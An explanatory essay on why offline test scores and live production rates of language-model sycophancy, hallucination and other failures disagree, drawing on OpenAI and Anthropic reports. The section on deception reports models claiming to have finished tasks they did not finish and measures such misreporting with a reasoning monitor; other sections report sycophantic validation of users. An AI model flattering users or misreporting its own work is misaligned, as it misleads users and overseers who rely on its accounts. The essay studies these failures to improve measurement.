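# Why offline tests and live measurements of language model behavior disagree

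## What offline evaluations and live measurements count

Sycophancy and hallucination are two patterns of bad replies from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Sycophancy means flattering, agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. In an example from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a user describes a fight with a partner, and the model agrees that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story. Hallucination means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, such as confidently giving the wrong year when a user asks when the bridge in their town opened.

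Developers can measure how often a model behaves in a certain way through offline evaluations or live measurements. An offline evaluation runs a model on a prepared set of conversations, outside the live product, and grades its replies. A live measurement (companies also say "online") is any measurement taken on real users' conversations with a deployed or trial model. Developers also have experts chat with a new model, but the impressions they form don't show how often a behavior occurs.

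Both terms appear in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that OpenAI published alongside the model. For sycophancy, OpenAI defines an offline evaluation as a fixed set of messages that resemble production traffic (the conversations users have with a deployed model) and could elicit a bad response. These two criteria conflict, because most production traffic is not especially likely to elicit a bad response. Much of the disagreement between offline and live numbers comes from this conflict.

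### One reply, measured offline

A conversation like the one about the partner usually ends up in a test set because models get it wrong. A hard-prompt set is a collection of test conversations chosen because they are likely to produce failures. OpenAI built one, the Production Benchmarks, after its older standard test for forbidden content stopped being informative because recent models passed nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new benchmarks as deliberately difficult and built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. Users sometimes choose the conversations without knowing it. One of the hallucination tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to an earlier system card, consists of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Anthropic's stress test for sycophancy uses conversations that people submitted through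 the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new model has to continue from that point.

Next, a version of the model answers, typically a candidate for release and often without all the systems used in the live product. OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, which are the filters and other protections around the live model. In the August update, it also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, saying that most use happens there. Leaving out the safeguards can greatly affect what a score means. For example, ChatGPT has an extra protection meant to stop graphic erotic text before it reaches anyone, so a reply that fails the offline test for sexual content may be one that no user would have seen.

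A grader, either a person or a model, then labels whether the reply shows the behavior. In large tests, the grader is nearly always another language model that follows written criteria. OpenAI had people check the GPT-5 hallucination grader's verdicts on individual claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, so the agreement rate does not directly measure the grader's accuracy.

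The evaluation's result is the share of replies in the set that the grader marked as failures. OpenAI's safety tables usually report the share that passed instead, so a score of 0.93 means that 7% failed.

### The same reply, measured live

When a real user types the same complaint into the app, the reply comes from whatever model version the company is serving that person, along with the product's instructions, all its safeguards, and perhaps some memory of earlier chats. The company later runs a grader over a random sample of replies. The share that fails estimates prevalence, which is the share of production traffic, measured in a stated unit, that shows a behavior.

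A percentage tells readers little unless they know its denominator. Anthropic sampled a million conversations, kept one per user, which left about 639,000, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic grader to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, and found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. Those sycophantic conversations make up about half a percent of all 639,000, but this figure leaves out any sycophancy in conversations about other things.

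Hallucinations can also be counted per claim or per reply, and the rates differ because one reply can make many claims. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, then about a third of its twenty-claim replies contain at least one error. OpenAI reported both kinds of count for GPT-5's standard model on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims containing an error was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower. Both figures describe the same improvement, though the second also excludes minor errors.

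A "random sample of traffic" doesn't cover all traffic either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimated live rates at OpenAI from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, OpenAI's own employees and any conversation with a file attached.

### What the model did and whether people liked it

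Live measurements come in two kinds, and merging them causes confusion. One kind grades behavior, as above, such as whether a reply was sycophantic. The other records how users react. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals in use: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of usage. Retention, or whether people come back, belongs in the same group. These are approval signals, which are evidence that users like a response and can be collected without anyone reviewing the reply.

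An A/B test can measure either a model's behavior or users' reactions to it. The test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares whatever outcome the company chooses to record. A claim that a model "did well in A/B tests" is therefore nearly meaningless unless readers know what the company counted. OpenAI has used A/B tests in both ways. For GPT-5, it graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and reported the change in the prevalence of sycophancy. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, A/B tests showed that users liked the model, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

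Users probably mark down a botched calculation, as a grader would, but there is direct evidence that user ratings and grader judgments don't move together for sycophancy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran graders over 1.5 million Claude conversations, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the model's, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among moderate and severe cases of that type, the usual mechanism was sycophantic validation. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those the graders flagged as moderate or severe had thumbs-up rates above the baseline.

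People who press a rating button are not a random sample of users, so this result does not give the approval rate for such conversations in general. It does show that live measures of behavior and of user reaction can point in opposite directions even when both are computed correctly. When an offline sycophancy test disagrees with an approval signal, there may be nothing to reconcile, because they measure different things.

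### The two rates in symbols

For behavior measures the comparison is at least meaningful, and a little notation helps to see what it requires. Call the part of a conversation up to and including a given user message the conversation prefix, *h*. A system *S*, meaning the model plus whatever surrounds it, produces a reply *y*. A grader *g* returns 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Write *Q* for the distribution of test conversations and *P* for production traffic. Then

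$$R_{\text{offline}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q,\; y \sim S_{\text{test}}(h)}\left[\,g_{\text{test}}(h, y)\,\right]$$

$$R_{\text{live}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P,\; y \sim S_{\text{live}}(h)}\left[\,g_{\text{live}}(h, y)\,\right]$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The formulas differ in three places: the conversations, the system and the grader. If all three match, the rates agree apart from sampling noise. If any of them differs, the rates can still coincide, but only by luck, as when a harder set of conversations happens to offset a more lenient grader.

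A larger test set does not bring *Q* closer to *P*. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Both belong to *Q*. The first is an average over the test items, and the second is an average over all the questions those items represent. Adding more items of the same sort brings these two averages closer together. A million hard prompts, for example, would give a developer an extremely precise estimate of how a model behaves on hard prompts, but not of how it behaves on prompts drawn from *P*.

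### Level, direction and ranking

Offline and live rates can disagree in three ways, and an invented example shows all of them. In this example, 1% of production conversations are tempting ones, like the quarrel with the partner, and the hard-prompt set contains only such conversations. Every model has the same grader and the same surroundings, so only the mix of conversations differs. The live rate is then 0.01 times the failure rate on tempting conversations plus 0.99 times the failure rate on ordinary ones.

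| Invented model | Tempting conversations (the offline rate) | Ordinary conversations | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 0.30% |
| B | 20% | 0.3% | 0.50% |
| C | 25% | 0.02% | 0.27% |

Model A fails on 30% of prompts in the offline test and in 0.3% of conversations in use. These rates disagree in level by a factor of a hundred, but both are correct because they measure different things. The offline test is useful because it produces enough failures to study. A thousand hard prompts would produce about three hundred failures, while a thousand random conversations would contain about three, too few to learn anything from. Real rates can be even lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 replies that break the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns, or about one in a random sample of ten thousand turns. OpenAI accordingly presents its hallucination sets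 as a sensitive signal for research and warns that their values do not reflect production prevalence. It would therefore be a mistake to report, from the offline result, that model A flatters its users 30% of the time.

Other gaps in level come from problems such as a faulty grader or a safeguard missing from the test. You can't distinguish these from harmless gaps by size alone.

If the offline rate were always a hundred times the live rate, developers could easily convert one into the other. But in the table the ratio is 100 for model A, about 40 for model B and about 93 for model C. If the company replaced A with B, the offline failure rate would fall by a third, while the live rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%, because B is slightly worse on the ordinary conversations that make up nearly all of the traffic. This disagreement in direction matters more than a disagreement in level, because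 developers mostly use these numbers to decide whether a new version is better than the old one.

In August 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations about self-harm, with a language model playing a difficult user. The share of acceptable replies was 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the model it was replacing, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on the subject in online experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity. The online experiments showed no change rather than an improvement, and for a rare behavior, seeing no increase in bad replies is weaker evidence than measuring a decrease.

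When Williams and Sheahan's group check forecasts against live rates, they score the direction of change separately from the rate itself. This seems right, because a forecast can correctly predict that a rate will rise and still be wrong about the rate by a factor of five. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, treats an accurate rate as the harder standard.

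The remaining disagreement is in ranking, which is the same problem as direction but with more than two models. From best to worst, the models rank B, C, A on the hard-prompt set in the table and C, A, B in live traffic, so the model that does best on the test does worst in use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how far the two orders diverge for real models. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. For each type of failure, they ranked the models by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in production, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average over 18 types of failure was 0.57. With five models,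 swapping only the best and third-best gives a correlation of 0.6.

WildChat contains ordinary conversations rather than deliberately hard prompts, and the comparison used the same safeguards offline and live. Even so, the offline ranking was informative about the live one but not a safe substitute for it. Some of the differences between the rankings are probably due to chance, since many of these failures are very rare. Much of the rest plausibly comes from the conversations used. WildChat's are two to three years old and mostly very short, and the predictions were worst for failures tied to tools and multi-step tasks, which WildChat hardly contains.

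## Published comparisons of test scores and live rates

Determining how far offline and live results diverge requires cases where one developer measured the same model change both ways. All the cases below come from OpenAI, which has published some live results alongside its test scores since it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran the live measurements and chose which results to publish, so these cases are a poor guide to how often the two disagree at other companies.

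The table shows OpenAI's pass scores as failure rates, so lower is better. Instant models answer quickly, while Thinking models reason at length before answering. "Emotional reliance" refers to replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Some entries give only the direction of change.

| Old and new model | Behavior | Offline result | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 standard model | Sycophancy | Score 0.145 → 0.052 (down 64%) | Down 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) |
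| o3, GPT-5 Thinking | Deception | 47% → 17%, 61% → 11% and 87% → 9% on three tests | 4.8% → 2.1% on representative conversations |
| GPT-5 of August 2025, October update | Mental health | 73% → 8% (down 89%) | Down 65% |
| Same | Self-harm | 23% → 9% (down 61%) | Down 65%, with added safeguards |
| Same | Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% (down 94%) | Down about 80% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better |
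| GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | 6.4% → 11.6% | No increase seen |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 1.3% → 3.5%, not significant | No increase seen |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June), GPT-5.6 Sol | Self-harm, simulated users | 3.3% → 9.9%, significant | No increase seen |

Both scores in each offline pair come from the same document. This matters because OpenAI changes its tests and graders between releases. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hateful content in the May 2026 system card and 1.000 in the August one. Comparing the old model's score from one card with the new model's score from the next could therefore show an improvement that came only from changes to the tests or graders.

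### Both measurements improve, by different amounts

Offline and live results match most closely for sycophancy. From the latest GPT-4o to GPT-5's standard model, the score on OpenAI's offline test fell by 64%, and the live figures fell by 69% and 75%. However, the offline figure is a score rather than an explicit count of bad replies. If the grader gave partial marks for mild flattery, the number of sycophantic replies could have fallen by more or less than 64%. OpenAI also gave the live results only as relative changes, so nobody outside the company can compare the absolute levels.

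This was also an easy case, because the training, the offline test and the live traffic all involved similar conversations and probably similar standards for sycophancy. During training, OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies to production-like conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward. The match is therefore good evidence that the training carried over to real users, but weaker evidence that an offline test would predict live sycophancy in a model not trained this way.

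The deception results agree in direction but not in size. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by claiming that the model finished a task when it did not. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, the previous reasoning model, on three tests built to provoke deception: coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, browsing with broken tools, and questions about images that OpenAI had taken out. On these tests, o3's deception rate was 2.8, 5.5 and 9.7 times that of GPT-5 Thinking.

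A monitoring model also read both models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. It flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive, a ratio of 2.3. This is the closest to a live measurement of deception that OpenAI reported, but it isn't quite one because the GPT-5 version was near-final rather than the released product.

The 2.3-fold drop in ordinary use is smaller than the drop on any of the three tests. If all of o3's deception in ordinary use had come from situations like those in the tests, and GPT-5 had improved as much in those situations as it did on the tests, the overall rate would have fallen by a factor of at least 2.8, because the combined improvement can't be smaller than the smallest of the three. So either ordinary use includes other kinds of deception that the training reduced less, or GPT-5 improved less in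 the situations the tests imitate than it did on the tests themselves.

Both are plausible. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, tasks with disabled tools, and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Each of the three tests therefore closely resembled part of its training. In the representative conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5 was more deceptive than o3 in one category, which was leaving out citations that its instructions required, often when it had no relevant source to cite.

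AbstentionBench, a fourth test, made by outside researchers, measures whether a model declines to answer questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of the time and o3 44%, so the share of questions that the model should have declined but answered fell only from 56% to 47%, a ratio of 1.2. The improvement in GPT-5's honesty therefore ranges from a factor of 1.2 to nearly 10, depending on the test.

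Two months later OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, this time to improve its replies to users in distress, and published both offline and live measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Each offline test contained more than a thousand difficult conversations. On the mental health test, which concentrates on psychosis and mania, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%. Failures therefore fell by a factor of about nine on the test, compared with about three in production traffic. For emotional reliance, failures fell by a factor of 17 on the test and five in production traffic.

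Self-harm is the exception, with a slightly larger improvement live than offline. But OpenAI's live figure for self-harm reflects both the new model and safeguards introduced over the same period, and the published figure doesn't separate their effects. The live mental health figure covers only challenging mental health conversations in production traffic, but the offline test still showed a much bigger gain.

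OpenAI also had clinicians compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than those in the automated tests, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the automated and live comparisons measured improvement over the August version of GPT-5, not GPT-4o.

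### The test gets worse and live behavior does not

Offline tests and live measurements can disagree about whether a model has improved, as well as by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance but better in early A/B tests. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the A/B result.

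The same document allows three more comparisons of direction, all with low confidence in the live measurements. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on mental health in both measurements. GPT-5.1 Instant got worse on emotional reliance in both, but on mental health it was slightly worse offline and slightly better live. Including the emotional reliance result for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the offline and live measurements agree in two comparisons and conflict in two. That result is the only one of the four that is hard to attribute to noise in the live data, although the offline drop was small and may be partly noise.

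OpenAI then reported a similar conflict in the system cards for three 2026 releases. In each case, the new model did worse than its predecessor on a test, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online experiments and promised to investigate the disparity. The evidence differs between the three cards, although the wording is nearly the same.

The first was OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, published in March 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in two tests, one with fixed conversations and one with a simulated user. According to scores OpenAI published in May, the failure rate on the fixed test rose from 6.4% to 11.6%. OpenAI said the model's drops on graphic violence and violent crime had low statistical significance, but did not say whether the self-harm drop was significant.

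The May case is the weakest example of a disparity, and there may be none to investigate, because the drop on the emotional reliance test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) was not statistically significant. Two other drops in that release were statistically significant, with failures rising from 13.3% to 29.7% on gore and from 14.3% to 19.4% on sexual content. OpenAI checked these two drops with a McNemar test, which uses only the conversations where the two models received different grades to determine whether one model failed more of them than chance would explain.

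OpenAI's statement about online experiments in that system card covered self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but left out gore and sexual content, where the test results were strongest. For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to the extra protection in ChatGPT that stops graphic erotic text, which is a reasonable but partial answer. The published results don't show whether users saw more gore.

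The August case, GPT-5.6 Sol, is the best documented of the three. Its failures in simulated self-harm conversations tripled, but its pass score on OpenAI's fixed-conversation test for self-harm barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. The two offline tests therefore gave different results, and the online result resembles the fixed test more than the simulated one.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the simulated self-harm test also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scored 0.901, below the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant (0.967) but well above the May update (0.852), the original GPT-5.5 Instant (0.839) and GPT-5.3 Instant (0.816). The June update may have improved more on this test than in real use, in which case the later fall exaggerates what users lost. Live rates for the May and June versions would show whether it did.

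OpenAI did not state in any of these three releases how large a rise its online experiments could have detected, so it is unclear how reassuring "no increase" is. Later test scores don't resolve the August disparity either. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol showed no significant difference from GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated-user tests. To study everyday behavior, OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo about 50,000 coding tasks from its staff's traffic, which is still an offline measurement.

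### Hard prompts and the direction of live change

The system cards contain a handful of cases, and OpenAI chose which live results to mention in them. Williams and colleagues more systematically compared 27 changes, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive releases of OpenAI's Thinking models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For each change, they checked whether failures on the hard-prompt set had moved in the same direction as the live rate.

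The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of 16 of the 27 changes in the live rate. Coin flips would do at least that well about a fifth of the time. Many of the changes were too small to matter much, such as a move from 5.6 to 5.5 replies per 100,000, but the hard prompts did no better on the larger ones. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted seven correctly, while replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted 12.

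| Release | Category | Live rate per 100,000 replies | Hard-prompt failures | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 0.9% → 8.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 24.1% → 29.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | No |
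| GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Nonviolent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | 16.3% → 7.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 0.9% → 3.4% | Yes |
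| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | No |

For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the hard prompts and the live rate moved in opposite directions at all three releases. At GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the hard prompts more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell 44%, from 35.2 to 19.7 replies per 100,000. A developer who had only the test would have expected users to receive more help with violent crimes, but they received less. At GPT-5.2, the test result improved while the live rate rose by a quarter, and at GPT-5.4, the test result got worse while the live rate fell by more than a third.

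Three of the six misses in the table are ties. No model failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so the test could not show a change, even though the live rate rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 over the three releases. Counting ties as misses is fair for judging whether the test would have warned anyone, but harsh for judging whether a change on the hard prompts is informative when one occurs. Without the ties, the hard prompts were right in seven of ten large changes and in 16 of all 24 changes. Coin flips would get at least 16 of 24 right about 8% of the time.

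Even that figure makes the test look better than it is, because the 24 results are not independent. At GPT-5.1, failures rose in all eight categories that had any, and at GPT-5.2 they fell in all eight. For these two releases, the hard prompts in effect produced one result for the whole model, first worse and then better. Live rates did not move together. At GPT-5.1, they rose in five categories and fell in four. Perhaps a general shift in how readily a model engages with borderline requests affects the whole hard-prompt set, while other influences outweigh it in ordinary traffic.

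The live rates come from successive periods of deployment, not from A/B tests, so the users and their requests changed along with the model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehavior rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it did between models. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect a change in traffic that no test of the model could have predicted.

A test that is unreliable on direction might still be useful if developers could learn how its scores relate to live rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tried this. For each category they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models,

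$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where *x* is the failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* is the live rate, and then used GPT-5.4's test result to estimate its live rate. Seven of the nine estimates came within about a factor of two. The other two were far too low: 0.7 per 100,000 for nonviolent wrongdoing, against a live rate of 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, against 4.6. In both categories GPT-5.4 had not failed a single hard prompt.

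Even the decent estimates are somewhat suspect, because each line is based on only three models. For violent wrongdoing, the published rates give a slope α of about −0.6, so the formula predicts that a model that fails more of the hard prompts will fail less often in real use. The resulting estimate of 23.7 per 100,000 was fairly close to the actual 15.9, but mostly because the live rate had changed little.

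## What counts as sycophancy or hallucination

When Williams and colleagues compared failures on hard prompts with failures in live traffic, they sorted both into the same nine content categories. Comparisons of sycophancy or hallucination often lack such a shared standard, because each word covers several behaviors and developers can count each behavior in several ways.

### Four tests of sycophancy

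Researchers test for sycophancy in at least four situations: when a user objects to a correct answer, states an opinion, shows the model some work, or describes a personal conflict. The table's frequencies come from Anthropic's study of personal guidance on Claude, which gives some idea of how common pushback and personal conflicts are but doesn't cover the other two situations.

| Situation | What the grader checks | Is there a correct answer? | How common it is |
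|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Whether the model abandons a correct answer | Yes | In 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of other guidance conversations; unknown for factual questions |
| Stated opinion | Whether the answer moves toward the user's view | For facts, but not for opinions | Unknown |
| Praise | Whether the praise exceeds the merit of the work | Rarely | Unknown |
| Personal conflict | Whether the model takes the user's side without good grounds | Rarely, though some tests use a crowd's verdict | Relationship guidance makes up about 0.7% of all conversations |

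Sycophancy is easiest to grade when the user pushes back on a fact. The model answers a question correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the grader checks whether the model changes its answer. The test has to start from a correct answer, because a model that gives up a wrong answer is helping the user.

Real guidance conversations have no reference answers to grade against. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the person pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Some people who push back also add details, which may be one-sided but may also justify changing the advice. A live grader therefore has to decide whether the model changed its answer because of pressure or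 because of new information.

A pushback test would also miss most of the sycophancy that Anthropic found. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But users pushed back in only about 16% of guidance conversations, so roughly three quarters of the sycophantic ones involved no pushback.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how most earlier tests measured sycophancy toward stated opinions. Researchers asked a question with a known answer, such as which country produced the most rice in 2020, and added "I think it's India" to one version and "I think it's China" to another. A sycophantic model changes its answer to match the stated belief. For political statements, such as that the government should never raise taxes, researchers compared the model's replies with the spread of views in public opinion surveys.

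Unlike live measurement, this design can show whether the user's view caused the answer, because it asks the same question with different user beliefs. A real conversation happens only once, so a live grader can see that the model agreed with the user but not whether it would have given the same answer to a user with a different view. Developers could rerun an edited copy of the conversation, but that would be an offline evaluation.

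Praise is harder to grade because someone has to judge the work first. An offline test can use an essay with planted flaws, but a live grader has to judge whatever the user wrote. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them excessively, while the newer Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. Almost any grader would get that case right, but mild overpraise of a decent short story is much harder to identify.

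### Validation in personal advice

People who ask for advice rarely state a belief that anyone can check. Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called ELEPHANT for such cases, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They call a reply socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding correcting or imposing on them.

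The benchmark has two parts. One contains 3,027 open-ended questions about relationships, loneliness, emotional exhaustion and similar troubles, along with people's answers to them. Cheng's group collected replies from eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now several generations old. GPT-4o then labeled each reply for four behaviors.

| Behavior | Average of eight models | Human answers |
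|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without critique) | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language (hedged suggestions) | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action (advice to cope or reflect instead of changing the situation) | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the framing (leaving the user's premises unchallenged) | 90% | 60% |

These numbers are high partly because the definitions are broad. One reply that counts as indirect language tells a person with depression and social anxiety that it's great they recognize their progress, then offers strategies that "might help". Many people would call that reply tactful. The human answers give the percentages some context, but Cheng's group does not treat them as correct, and some are very blunt ("End it."). The gap shows that the models were much gentler than the people who answered, but only part of that gentleness is sycophancy in the usual, narrower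 sense.

The other part of ELEPHANT is closer to the narrower sense. It uses 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment blamed the poster in 2,000 of them and did not in the other 2,000. In one post, the poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without trash bins. The top commenter replied that visitors should take their trash home when a park has no bins, while GPT-4o's response commended the poster's intention to clean up.

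When the top comment had blamed the author, the models cleared the author in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. This is probably an underestimate, because the grader treated a reply as blaming the author if it acknowledged any wrongdoing. A model that blamed everyone would score a perfect 0%, so the measure makes sense only alongside the error rate on the 2,000 other posts.

### Validation in real conversations

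Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Sycophantic relationship advice occurred in about 0.2% of all conversations with Claude.

ELEPHANT's 42% covers only people whom the crowd had blamed, so the gap between it and Anthropic's 25% doesn't show that Claude does better than the older models or that the benchmark is harder than real life. If half of all people describing a conflict were in the wrong, as in the Reddit set, the models would wrongly clear 21% of the whole group, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

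Even that similarity means little, because the same reply could pass one standard and fail the other. Under the Reddit standard, it is correct to tell a blameless user that they are in the right. But agreeing outright that the other person is in the wrong can be sycophantic under Anthropic's standard even when it is true, because Claude has heard only one side. Anthropic's standard seems better for a chatbot that can't question the other person, but it makes the rate depend on how confident a reply sounds as well as whose side it takes.

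Researchers also disagree about how common such conversations are. Cheng and colleagues describe personal advice and support as the most frequent use of language models, while Anthropic found personal guidance in only about 6% of Claude conversations. Claude's users are not typical of all chatbot users, and Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. With a broader definition, Anthropic would have counted more conversations as guidance and might have measured a different rate of sycophancy in them. Rates are much lower when the harm is defined more strictly. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that severe distortion of a user's beliefs was rare.

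There is only weak evidence that a model that flatters more in one situation also flatters more in others, so it matters which definition of sycophancy a study uses. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model overall on ELEPHANT, but the most sycophantic in an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues, which used questions with checkable answers. The ranking also changed within ELEPHANT. Two Mistral models gave the least emotional validation, while Gemini did best on the other behaviors in the open-ended questions.

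Anthropic does have some evidence that improvements carry over from one subject to another. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations, and in its stress test the model was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships and also improved on other kinds of guidance. Anthropic warns that it can't attribute the improvement to that training, since much else changed between the models. The test also applied the same criteria to every topic, so it doesn't show that a model that validates users less will also hold on to a correct answer in arithmetic. The GPT-5 system card doesn't break down its offline sycophancy score or its live rate by situation, so the similar falls in the two could reflect different mixtures of these behaviors.

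### Errors per claim and per reply

Hallucination is easier to define, because most factual claims are either true or false. The difficulty is choosing what to divide the errors by.

To count errors in a long reply, a grader first has to split it into claims. In OpenAI's tests on two public prompt sets, the model o3 listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. It then searched the web to check the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. Graders can use such labels to calculate an error rate per claim or per response.

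If a reply makes *n* claims and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A per-claim error rate can't be converted into a per-response rate without knowing how the errors cluster. If 2% of claims are wrong and every reply makes twenty claims, about a third of replies would contain an error if errors were independent (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The figure would be 40% if no reply contained more than one error, and only 2% if all the errors fell in replies that were entirely wrong. Real errors are not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get most of a biography wrong.

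Longer replies can also hide an improvement in accuracy per claim. Suppose a model makes ten claims per reply and gets 5% of them wrong. If errors are independent, about 40% of its replies contain at least one error. If its successor makes 23% fewer errors per claim but thirteen claims per reply, about 40% of its replies still contain at least one error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per reply. The gap was smaller for the previous release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full replies were 18% less likely to contain any errors.

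Neither per-claim nor per-response rates are always better. A model can lower its per-claim error rate by padding its replies with safe, trivial facts, without removing any errors. Per-response rates penalize fuller answers, even when the user wanted one. Developers comparing offline and live results should at least use the same unit for both, and it helps to publish the number of claims per reply as well.

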